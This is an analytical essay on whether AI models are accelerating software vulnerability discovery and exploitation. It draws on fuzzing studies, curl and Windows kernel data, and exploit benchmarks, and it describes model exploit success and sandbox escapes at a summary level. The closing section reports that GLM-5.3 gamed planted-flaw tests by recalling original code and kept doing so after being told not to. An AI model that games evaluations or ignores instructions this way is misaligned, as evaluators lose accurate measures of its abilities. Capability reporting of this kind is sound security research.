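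Progress can also stall and then resume. Böhme tried to predict how much of libjpeg-turbo's code the fuzzer AFL would have run at later times. After ten minutes, coverage was 70.5%. The method predicted 71.7% five minutes later, but the actual figure was 83.3%, because AFL builds on inputs that have already reached new code, so one lucky input can lead to many others. After an hour, coverage was 87.2%, and the method's prediction of 87.6% for the second hour was exactly right. AFL might have seemed nearly finished, but by the tenth hour it had reached 96.6%. A new AI model could likewise restart a search that had seemed exhausted.

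### What more computing buys

In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk studied the effect of running the same fuzzer on more machines. They used more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, they could find the same bugs in half the time. Finding additional bugs in the same time took many more machines, and each new bug could require doubling the number again.

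Each new flaw tends to take more random inputs to find than the last, because flaws differ enormously in how often a random input triggers them. If one input in a million triggers the easiest flaw, one in two million the next, one in four million the one after that, and so on, each doubling of the inputs uncovers roughly one more flaw. Finding ten more flaws would then take about a thousand times as much computing.

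If this pattern held for all vulnerability discovery, doubling computing power every year would yield the same number of new flaws each year, so discovery would not speed up. But Böhme and Falk studied fuzzers, which find flaws largely by chance, whereas a language model can read the code and work out where to look. Running one model repeatedly probably does bring diminishing returns, since it will keep finding the flaws that are easiest for it. A better model can make hard flaws easy to find, so discovery could still speed up if the models keep improving.

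The result is more encouraging for defenders. An attacker can easily find the flaws a defender's fuzzer has already found, but the defender can repair them first. An attacker with the same fuzzer and a similar budget would then have little left to find.

### Does software run out of flaws?

Researchers can also check whether vulnerability reports for a program decline as it ages. Eric Rescorla tried this in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), using a public database of vulnerabilities. He followed reports for particular programs over time, and also grouped flaws by when they had entered the software. He found no clear decline, so he couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. If the rate was constant, he argued, finding and patching flaws might be doing little to make software safer. But his analysis could have missed a real decline, especially because the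 records weren't designed for this purpose.

*Milk or Wine* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, had better data because it studied a single operating system, OpenBSD, and traced each vulnerability to the version that introduced it. It covered 15 releases over seven and a half years. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 were already present in the first release studied. The paper found strong statistical evidence that reports of these 87 declined, but the decline was slow, since it took at least 2.6 years for people to report half of them.

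Separating old flaws from new ones matters because programmers can add new flaws while old ones are removed, so the total number of reports may stay level even though fewer old flaws remain. In OpenBSD, 61% of the code at the end of the study had not changed since before the first release, which gave searchers a stable body of code to examine. In software that changes faster, the number of reports might not decline at all.

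Neither study could measure how hard people were looking. Reports can fall because fewer flaws remain or because researchers have moved on, and they can stay level as flaws become scarcer because better tools find more of those that remain. The 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic found in OpenBSD must have been there for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. The decline they measured was probably real, but only for flaws that people could find with the methods of the time.

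### Finding the same flaw twice

Rediscovery occurs when separate searches, carried out in the ordinary course of events, find the same flaw. Governments care how often this happens because an agency that keeps a flaw secret for its own use is betting that nobody else will find it. Two studies from 2017 estimated quite different rates of rediscovery.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the American research institute RAND, uses information from a private source on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. On average, an exploit and its underlying flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after the initial discovery. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile each year.

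For *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly from the records of open-source software such as Firefox, Chrome and Android. They counted how often separate people had reported the same flaw, and concluded that 15% to 20% of flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the figure was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90.

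The two groups measured different things. RAND's exploits came from skilled people who intended to keep them secret, and so had reason to avoid flaws that others could easily find. RAND could also detect only rediscoveries that became public, so it would have missed another government with the same exploit. Herr and his colleagues studied products that many researchers were examining at once, often with similar tools and in the hope of a reward. These differences would all make Herr's rediscovery rate higher than RAND's. But quick repairs would lower it, because they leave little time for a second person to report the same flaw.

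The lower rate allows a rough estimate of the supply of flaws. If the stockpile was a fair sample of all flaws of its kind, outsiders were finding about 5.7% of those flaws each year, so the whole supply was 1 / 0.057, or between 17 and 18 years' worth of finds at the existing pace. If the pace doubled every year and nobody added new flaws, the supply would last only a little over four years, so even a low rediscovery rate doesn't guarantee decades of accelerating discovery. The supply may have been smaller still, because the stockpile probably favoured flaws that others would miss.

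People would often find the same flaws if there were very few, but also if there were thousands and everyone noticed the same easy ones, so a high rate of rediscovery doesn't show that flaws are sparse. The rate could also rise because people use similar AI models, even if the number of flaws stayed the same.

### PHP2Shell

Two flaws known as PHP2Shell show how hard it can be to decide what counts as an independent discovery. Both were in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. When a web request ran out of memory, PHP could leave behind unfinished data or a reference to memory it had already released. A later request might then treat either as valid, which could let an attacker take over the server without a password.

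The security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that Calif and OpenAI's own researchers both identified the first exploitable flaw on 11 August. According to Calif's timeline, as reported in OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje*, its researcher had already found several routes of attack on 1 August, and the company told PHP on 11 August. Wiz, another security firm, says it found the first flaw on 19 August. Wiz could still find it in current versions because PHP didn't release a fix until 21 October.

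Flaws that had been in PHP for more than a decade were discovered two or three times within days, but the discoveries may not have been independent. Calif and OpenAI were working in a joint programme, so their work hardly counts as two separate searches. Wiz has a better claim to independence. It mainly credits Google's model Gemini 4 Argon, but OKDIARIO reports that it also used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same OpenAI model that Calif used. The extent of the overlap is also unclear, since Tom's Hardware describes Wiz as finding an additional vulnerability, while OKDIARIO reports that it found the same two flaws as Calif.

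The first flaw was not entirely new, either. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, traced it to a 2024 security audit, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The maintainers had struggled to agree on a fix, partly because nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code on a server. For that flaw, the advance in August was largely in working out how to exploit it. A human at Calif had also decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004, according to a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

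Even if two teams found the same flaw independently, that would be weak evidence that rediscovery has become more common. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that outsiders find a particular flaw within eight days is about one in 800. But the CVE catalogue gained more than 10,000 entries in August 2026 alone. If the same rate applied to all of them, a second team would have found about a dozen within eight days. To learn whether the rate has risen, researchers would also have to count the flaws that only one team found.

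## Whether heavily scanned software is running out of vulnerabilities

Schneier predicts that the number of flaws found each year will rise and then fall, because finding and repairing a program's flaws faster leaves fewer to find later. In his April 2026 essay, he expects the subtle flaws that remain to become more valuable to attackers, who might use them sparingly to avoid revealing them. But he also says nobody knows how many vulnerabilities there are or how easy they are to find.

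### From sparse search to dense search

Timothée Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* (2026), makes a fuller case that vulnerabilities will run out. He argues that a shortage of skilled labour has always limited the search, so defenders and attackers have each examined only a small part of the world's code and seldom found the same flaws. This "sparse sampling", as Chauvin calls it, favours attackers, because their arsenal consists of the flaws they have found and defenders have not.

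Fuzzing didn't change this much, because someone has to do a lot of work to set up a fuzzer for each part of a program. Chauvin points out that fuzzers reach very little of the code in many critical projects and can hardly test network protocols. AI models need much less preparation. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and the model searched many codebases that nobody had searched with AI before. Chauvin sees this as the first step towards dense sampling, where defenders look almost everywhere. If defenders found every flaw, attackers would have no zero-days left.

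Attackers could still do well along the way. Suppose a program has 1,000 equally findable flaws, and the two sides search it independently. If each side finds 5%, the attackers find 50 flaws and the defenders repair two or three of those, leaving 47 or 48. If each side finds half, the attackers are left with 250. They still have 160 at 80%, and their total doesn't fall back to 47 or 48 until each side finds 95%. Defenders do much better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which Chauvin thinks they probably will if they run the same model on the same code.

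He guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods such as fuzzing, found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. One of his reasons is that vulnerabilities are often easy to spot for anyone looking for them in the right code, even if they are very hard to exploit. He also thinks severe flaws tend to be superficial, and cites results from eyeballvul, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities.

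Chauvin makes three main exceptions: use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released; race conditions, which appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order; and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. He is least sure how many of the cryptographic weaknesses remain to be found.

Chauvin's inference that no future model will find as many latent flaws as Mythos did doesn't follow from the 70–80% figure alone. Suppose the code had 1,000 severe flaws, of which earlier methods had found 500 and Mythos found another 250. That would be 75% of the total, but 250 flaws would remain, as many as Mythos found. Chauvin must therefore also assume that earlier methods had found well under half of the flaws. That is plausible for projects nobody had searched with AI, but less so for a browser that experts had examined for decades.

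He describes the percentage as his best guess and accepts that it is also reasonable to expect each generation of models to keep finding more elaborate flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, leans toward that second view, and in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) he expects future tools to find bugs that today's tools missed in the same code. The disagreement is about how much a better model finds in code that a good model has already searched.

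### curl

curl is a useful test because it is small, about 176,000 lines of C, and Stenberg publishes detailed figures. Several AI tools had already searched it before Mythos did. In eight to ten months they had prompted between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs.

On 6 May 2026 Stenberg received a Mythos scan of curl that listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. curl's security team spent some hours on them and accepted one, which it rated low in severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the other was an ordinary bug. Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that all the earlier AI tools had led to more fixes than Mythos. He thought this was natural because the first tools had easier bugs to find, and said that finding new ones was slowly getting harder. A month later an engineer from the security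 firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably using OpenAI's models. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the engineer found 22 issues, and Stenberg's team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.

Other people were reporting many more flaws in curl than those two searches found. Stenberg's *Release presentation* (2026) for March lists four security fixes, while his June *Release presentation* lists 18, a record for a single release. The October figure below is the number Stenberg announced shortly before the release in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026).

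| 2026 release | Days since previous release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Fixed per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 63 | 4 | 1.9 |
| April | 49 | 8 | 4.9 |
| June | 56 | 18 | 9.6 |
| September | 70 | 9 | 3.9 |
| October | 42 | 22 | 15.7 |

These five releases account for 61 vulnerabilities. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) said curl might publish close to 50 in the whole year.

The dip in September and the jump in October are misleading, because the maintainers took July off and refused all vulnerability reports that month. The October release presumably fixed some of the flaws that people would have reported then. The two releases together contain 31 fixes in 112 days, or 8.3 per 30 days, which is close to June's rate. Leaving out the days in July would raise that to 11.5. So the climb may have slowed after June, but it's hard to tell with a month missing.

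People were also searching much harder. By late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four or five times that of 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. Despite the increase, the team was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities in April, a slightly higher share than before AI-written reports became common. As with the OpenBSD study, the number of flaws found depends on both how many exist and how hard people look, and a count can't separate the two.

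The severity of curl's vulnerabilities looked more encouraging until the autumn. In May, Stenberg said that every curl vulnerability of the last few years had been low or medium severity, and that the last high-severity one was from October 2023. Then someone reported CVE-2026-92392, which he rated high and considered serious enough to bring the October release forward by a few weeks. If that flaw was already in the code on 6 May, Mythos missed the most severe vulnerability found in curl in three years.

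Mythos certainly missed a less serious vulnerability. The Mythos report covered curl's HTTP/2 code and found no memory errors anywhere in the program. Three months later, someone reported a use-after-free error in an HTTP/2 feature. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) traces the error to version 7.44.0, released in 2015. This doesn't refute Chauvin's guess, because the flaw has low severity and is one of the kinds he makes an exception for.

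Stenberg has proposed measuring progress by the age of vulnerabilities when they are found, which depends less on the number of reports. If tools were catching nearly everything, only new flaws would be left to find, so this age should fall towards zero. At the end of April 2026 he plotted the average and median ages for curl, and neither had begun to fall. The project wasn't fixing fewer bugs, either. He concluded that curl was not yet close to zero bugs, though he called data from a single project "super weak" statistically.

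The average age of all known vulnerabilities would in any case change slowly. If curl's first 188 had an average age of seven years and the next 18 were all brand new, the average would fall only to 6.4. It would be better to track the new finds separately. A ten-year-old flaw among them proves that earlier searchers missed something, but a series of young ones doesn't prove that old code is running out of flaws, because people may just be checking recent changes more carefully than old code.

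### Firefox and the Linux kernel

Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 confirmed flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla later credited a better model, Mythos Preview, with finding 271. Someone who had guessed after the first search that Opus had found three-quarters of the browser's flaws would have expected only about seven more.

The two figures may not be comparable, because Mozilla sometimes groups many memory errors under one CVE. Two weeks with Opus was also too short to search a browser exhaustively. But even if the true gap were several times smaller, Opus would still have found only a small share of the total. Chauvin's guess about Mythos could be wrong in the same way.

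Researchers tripled the number of vulnerabilities they found in the Linux kernel, largely by changing how they searched. WeLiveSecurity (2026), a site run by the security company ESET, describes a talk by Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University at the Black Hat security conference. He and his undergraduate students started from a newspaper report that Mythos had found 479 vulnerabilities in the kernel. Using older GPT models, they found about 300. They attributed the difference to the workflow around Mythos, the steps the system takes the model through. They then built similar workflows around three GPT models, which raised the count to about 600. Training the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities raised it to about 1,000.

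The other 700 flaws were already in the kernel when the first 300 were found, so 300 would have been far too low an estimate of the total. Even the 479 that Mythos reportedly found were less than half of the students' eventual count. But ESET's account doesn't include how many of the flaws kernel maintainers confirmed, so 1,000 may be too high. It also omits their severity, so it provides little evidence about Chauvin's estimate, which covers only severe flaws.

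ESET's writer still hopes for a "peak in discovery". He suggests that AI might eventually get through the last thirty years of software, after which only better models would find new vulnerabilities in it. He admits this may be misplaced optimism.

### The same Windows code, searched by seven models

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois published *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested different models on the same code. The benchmark, DeepBinary, covers twelve parts of the Windows kernel, including its file systems and network code, from a version dated 9 December 2025. An AI agent gets the compiled program without its source code or any hint of where flaws might be. It has a disassembler, which turns machine code into a readable form, and a debugger for inspecting a running copy of Windows.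 It can't use the internet to look up known flaws.

To get credit, an agent must write a program that crashes the Windows kernel from an ordinary user's account and explain the cause. An automated judge reruns the program on fresh copies of Windows. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Sol then checks whether the explanation fits the crash and whether the report duplicates an earlier one. Two reports count as duplicates if one minimal fix would stop both crashes.

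Each model could use up to three million output tokens, including its reasoning, on each of the twelve parts. A token is a word or piece of a word. The table shows the total number of flaws from all twelve parts.

| Model | Found in first two million tokens | Found in third million | Total | Cost | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 73 | 43 | 116 | $4,318 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 14 | 56 | $9,788 | $175 |
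| Grok 4.7 | 24 | 1 | 25 | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 2 | 19 | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 8 | 15 | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 8 | 5 | 13 | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | 4 | $92 | $23 |

Grok nearly ran out of flaws it could find while the code still contained many more. It found 18 in its first million tokens, 6 in its second and 1 in its third. It submitted twelve reports in that last million, but eleven were invalid or described flaws it had already found. DeepSeek's results fell similarly, from 10 to 7 to 2. GPT-6 Sol, however, found 51, 22 and 43 over the same intervals.

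Sol's late surge may be partly luck, because each model searched each part only once. Its search also became somewhat more expensive, rising from about $29 per flaw for the first 51 to about $43 for the next 65. OpenAI supported the research with a grant, and its model both scored highest and served as the judge. But people also reviewed the judge's decisions, and in this comparison they overturned only one of its 277 acceptances.

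The test also casts some doubt on Chauvin's view that flaws are easy to spot for anyone reading the right code. Kim and colleagues reran every successful crash on the September 2026 version of Windows, and 110 of the 248 findings still worked. In 77 of those 110 cases, another model had looked at the same function (a named section of the program) and never reported a flaw in it. In one case, all six other models had looked at the function early in their searches, but only GLM reported the flaw, after about 600,000 tokens. But machine code is harder to read than source code, and most of these surviving flaws were of lower severity.

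Even Sol had not found every flaw it could. Kim and colleagues ran it eleven times with different sets of tools, and it produced 324 findings that still worked in September. These covered 125 different flaws, at least 58 of which turned up in only one run. By the Good-Turing rule, the next finding from a similar run would have at least an 18% chance of being new.

Other people were finding flaws the models had missed. Kim and colleagues compared successive versions of Windows and identified 228 vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed in these parts of the kernel between January and September 2026. Only 58 of the fixes matched anything the seven models found in the main comparison. Microsoft released 171 of the fixes in the last three months of that period, at six times the monthly rate of the first half of the year.

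Chauvin's guess is more accurate if only the severe flaws count. The models made 64 findings that could have let an attacker run code remotely or gain greater privileges on the machine, and by September Microsoft had repaired the flaw behind 48 of them, or 75%. If the 64 were a fair sample, other searchers had removed about three-quarters of the severe flaws in nine months. But the sample probably wasn't fair, because a flaw that several models found counts several times, and such flaws are presumably easier to find. Of the 184 less severe findings, 100 still worked. Severe flaws may be running out sooner than minor ones, or Microsoft may just have repaired the severe ones first.

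### Flaws added and flaws fixed

The number of vulnerabilities in a program falls only if people fix more than programmers add:

vulnerabilities next year = vulnerabilities this year + flaws added − flaws fixed

Finding a flaw doesn't reduce the number left in the software until someone fixes it. The Arizona team was finding kernel flaws faster than it could write them up with proposed fixes, so some of the 1,000 it found presumably stayed in the kernel for a while.

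Suppose programmers add 50 flaws to a program each year, while searchers find and fix 10% of the flaws in it. The stock of flaws will settle at 500, because 10% of 500 is 50. Then a better model lets the searchers find 40% a year. They find 200 in the first year, and the stock falls to 350 once the year's 50 new flaws are added. In the following years they find 140, 104 and 82, and the yearly number keeps falling towards 50. This is the rise and fall that Schneier predicts. A second improvement would produce another peak, but in the long run searchers can't find more flaws each year than programmers add. Reaching that limit may take a long time if the initial stock is very large. The yearly number can keep rising indefinitely only if programmers keep adding more flaws as well.

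Some of the added flaws come from new features and others from repairs, because, Stenberg says, even the best current tools sometimes suggest fixes that are incomplete or wrong. But curl now also uses AI tools to review proposed changes, and *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* reports that they regularly catch mistakes before they enter the code.

Stenberg's figures allow a rough estimate of whether curl is fixing vulnerabilities faster than it adds them. In the four releases from March to September 2026, the project made 2,115 changes to its code and related files and fixed 39 vulnerabilities. The number remaining therefore fell if those changes added fewer than 39, or about one per 54 changes. Over its whole history up to September, curl had 215 known vulnerabilities in 39,608 changes, or one per 184. At that rate, the 2,115 changes would have added only 11 or 12.

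The true historical rate must be higher, because people are still finding old flaws. But if it had been one in 54 throughout, curl would have acquired about 730 vulnerabilities, and more than 500 of them would never have been found. That is possible, especially since later rewriting may have removed some by accident. It seems more likely that curl has fewer vulnerabilities now than it did in March, even though it has been publishing record numbers of them.

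Code written by AI could increase the number of vulnerabilities in software that is less heavily scanned. Schneier wrote in April that the quick custom programs people get from AI are "generally filled with vulnerabilities". He blames both the models, which learned partly from insecure code, and users who don't understand security. His example is OpenClaw, an AI assistant program, but he gives no measurements. He also says that the models are getting better at writing secure code, and that tools for finding flaws can help train them to do it.

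Even if AI improves code, the number of flaws might not fall. If AI halved the number of flaws per thousand lines but led people to write three times as much code, they would add 50% more flaws each year. Many of those flaws would be in small programs that one person uses briefly and deletes, and Schneier points out that attackers usually can't get such code to study. Others would be in software that stays on company networks for years, or in shared libraries that attackers could download and search.

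## Whether newer models are better at finding flaws, at exploiting them, or both

The argument's second step is that AI has become better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The evidence is much stronger for exploiting than for finding. Researchers can give two models the same known flaws and count the exploits that work. Finding flaws is harder to test because nobody knows how many a real program contains. People therefore rely mostly on counts of flaws found, which also depend on how hard people looked.

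### From a known flaw to a working exploit

In the earlier example, an overlong name would probably just crash the program. To take it over, an attacker has to work out what the adjacent memory holds and choose extra characters that change it in a useful way. The attacker may also have to get past defences, such as the random rearrangement of memory each time a program starts.

Until early 2026, AI models could rarely write working exploits for the flaws they found. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, a newer model, it produced working exploits 181 times.

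Outside researchers have since built harder tests. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 together with the patch, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw. It can earn credit for 16 achievements, which range from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. Ordinary programs score the results, without an AI judge. They also run the simpler attacks on the patched V8 to check that those attacks depend on the flaw, and repeat the advanced ones under several memory layouts so that an exploit can't pass by relying on one particular address.

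Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, report that every model could at least reach or trigger the flaws. The main obstacle was V8's sandbox, which walls off the memory that holds a page's JavaScript data. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it, and it achieved arbitrary code execution for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this with the standard tools, though one did for two flaws with a proprietary set. For one flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos built one that worked almost every time. Lee had discussed the same approach with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues were describing their own company's model, but the creators of ExploitBench verified the results.

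ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source programs. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to use the flaw to run code with privileges it shouldn't have and fetch a secret string from the test machine. An AI judge checks that the model used the intended flaw. The testers turn off several standard defences, so success doesn't guarantee a usable attack.

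| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits, several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitBench flaws taken to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym flaws exploited as intended, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws can lead to code execution. If the true share is 65%, about 584 flaws could be exploited this way, and Mythos exploited 27% of them.

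Both models sometimes captured the secret through a flaw other than the intended one. Opus did this 21 times and Mythos 69 times, a much smaller increase than the one in the table. Finding a different flaw takes some discovery, so these counts might be weak evidence that discovery improved less than exploitation. The evidence is weak because ExploitGym wasn't designed to measure that, and because a model that succeeds with the intended flaw doesn't need to find another.

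An older benchmark, CyberGym, requires much less. The model gets a description of each of 1,507 historical flaws and must write an input that crashes the program but not the patched version. CyberGym is now nearly saturated, meaning the best models score too high for it to distinguish them. Figures from the Chinese company Z.ai, reported by Baptista and Chen at Reuters but not independently verified, show this. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored about the same on CyberGym (84.5% and 83.8%), but on ExploitBench they scored 54.4% and 78.0%.

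### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fitted a straight line to the index scores since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of it the new models were. Mythos Preview reached its score about 7 months before the line would have (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

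Both models were probably ahead of trend, but it is very uncertain how far ahead Mythos was. One model above the trend line also can't show that the trend has become steeper, since the model may just have arrived early. Nearly all the benchmarks test exploit development or whole attacks, so the index doesn't measure discovery separately.

According to Epoch, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger than GPT-5.5. Epoch found two reasons why some people had concluded that the models were equally good. Anthropic also had an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and many of the first comparisons used benchmarks on which models already scored near the maximum, which hid the stronger version's lead.

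One benchmark in the index, SCONE-bench, tests both finding and exploiting flaws. It gives a model the code of a smart contract, a small program that holds and transfers cryptocurrency, and the model has to find a flaw and use it to steal the money in a simulation. Anthropic, which helped develop the benchmark, updated it with 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model. Only Mythos Preview could exploit one of the contracts, Makina, and if a few contracts held most of the money, the 75% gap exaggerates the difference in skill. The test also can't show whether a model that failed missed the flaw or found it but couldn't exploit it.

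### Models that anyone can download

Most of these results come from closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its numerical parameters, so anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), published by two government testing bodies, covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was about to become open-weight. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20.

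Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall because ExploitBench scores include credit for the earlier stages. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the exploits.

This gap soon narrowed. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic tested it on the same V8 flaws. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview did so in 56. That is 12% compared with 14%, a difference that could easily be chance. (These rates look low beside 21 out of 41 because they count every attempt, whereas the earlier figure counts each flaw that Mythos exploited at least once.)

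Z.ai's own ExploitBench figures make its model look weaker, but they compare it with the newer Mythos 5 and include partial credit. *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the model, says that the score for each task pools everything the model achieved in three runs. A model can therefore have a lower pooled score and still complete about as many exploits.

In another of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one to make a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in warning about open ones, but it reported a near tie, which a company exaggerating its own lead would be unlikely to do. Models from at least two developers have now become much better at developing exploits, so the improvement doesn't depend on one unusual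 model.

### More flaws, or more searching?

For discovery, Epoch looked at high-severity and critical vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise began when Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview.

But spending on the search rose at the same time. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had a programme of its own. Separating the effect of better models from that of more searching would require running an old and a new model on the same code with the same budget. Epoch knew of no unsaturated public test that could do this for source code. The Windows kernel benchmark gave each model an equal budget, but it compared different companies' current models, so the results don't show how much any one company's models had improved.

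The partners' accounts don't settle the question either. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said it hadn't found any new kinds of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that AI had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but it was crediting several leading models, including OpenAI's, so its claim is weak evidence about Mythos in particular. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found only one more vulnerability, a minor one.

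Figures in *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI and vulnerability research up to November 2026, suggest that much of the increase in CVE entries came from more people searching. The first ten months of 2026 had 2.1 times as many entries naming a finder as the same period in 2025, but 2.6 times as many different finders, so the average finder was credited with about a fifth fewer entries. People who had never received credit before earned 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025. Better tools could still have contributed, because AI may have enabled so many new people to find flaws.

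Lbath and colleagues also looked at severe flaws that had been in the code for at least ten years. From July to October 2026, people reported 6 to 11 times as many of these per month as in 2025. Most of the increase followed the rise in all reports, so it doesn't necessarily show a great improvement in finding flaws that earlier searchers had missed. Old flaws grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points as a share of those with known ages, and outside the Linux kernel, the age was known for just 2–3% of entries.

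Few entries name the tool that found the flaw. The number of entries crediting an AI system rose from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, but they still made up less than 3% of the total in each quarter. The true share of flaws found by AI must be higher, though nobody knows by how much.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

AISLE, a startup that sells AI security tools, argues that finding vulnerabilities as well as Mythos does doesn't require a model like Mythos. Epoch cites AISLE's claim that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. If so, many defenders could search in parallel with cheap models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that AISLE said in June 2026 that its own system was outperforming Mythos in several tests.

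Recognising a flaw is much easier when someone has already picked out the code that contains it. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a vulnerability, and a small model flags 90% of the vulnerable functions and 5% of the sound ones. If a tester shows it only the ten vulnerable functions, it flags nine and looks excellent. If it has to search the whole program, it flags the same nine along with about 500 sound functions, so fewer than 2% of its reports are right and someone has to check them all to find the nine flaws.

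Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would leave about ten false alarms, and nearly half the reports would be right. The model would be far more useful, even though it would recognise no more flaws than before. AISLE's result is therefore good evidence that small models can recognise these flaws, but it doesn't show that they could have found them in a large codebase at a reasonable cost.

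Better exploit development also helps with finding flaws, because a model that can write a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real before reporting it. Epoch thinks this largely explains Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery. It considers the model very capable at finding flaws but thinks earlier models were too, and that Mythos mainly produces fewer false alarms and judges severity better. So finding and exploiting flaws aren't entirely separate skills in practice, even if a test can measure them separately.

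Published rates of valid reports vary widely. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed. In mid-2025, companies had accepted 72% of 886 reports from an agent called XBOW, and that August a system for testing Android apps confirmed 97% of its own findings. Only about 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 were valid, but many came from people who had pasted in whatever a chatbot produced, so the low figure reflects careless use as well as weak models. The best systems were already very precise in 2025, and Mythos didn't obviously improve on them. However, its findings included flaws in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years, where new flaws are harder to find.

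None of these rates measures how many flaws a system missed. A system that reports only the most obvious flaws could be right every time and still miss nearly all the flaws in the code.

### Discovery or memory

Test designers can count the flaws a model misses by using flaws that were planted or already disclosed. But models are trained on public code and text, so they may have memorized the answers.

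Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model recalled from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that can recall the original code can find a planted flaw by looking for the lines that have changed. This wouldn't work on an undiscovered flaw, because the recalled version would contain it too. In some runs the recalled code only supported a finding the model had already made, so fewer than 80% of the successes depended on recall.

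Irregular has seen closed models do the same. In a separate test, it explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did. Memory might also have helped the systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge search for flaws planted in open-source projects.

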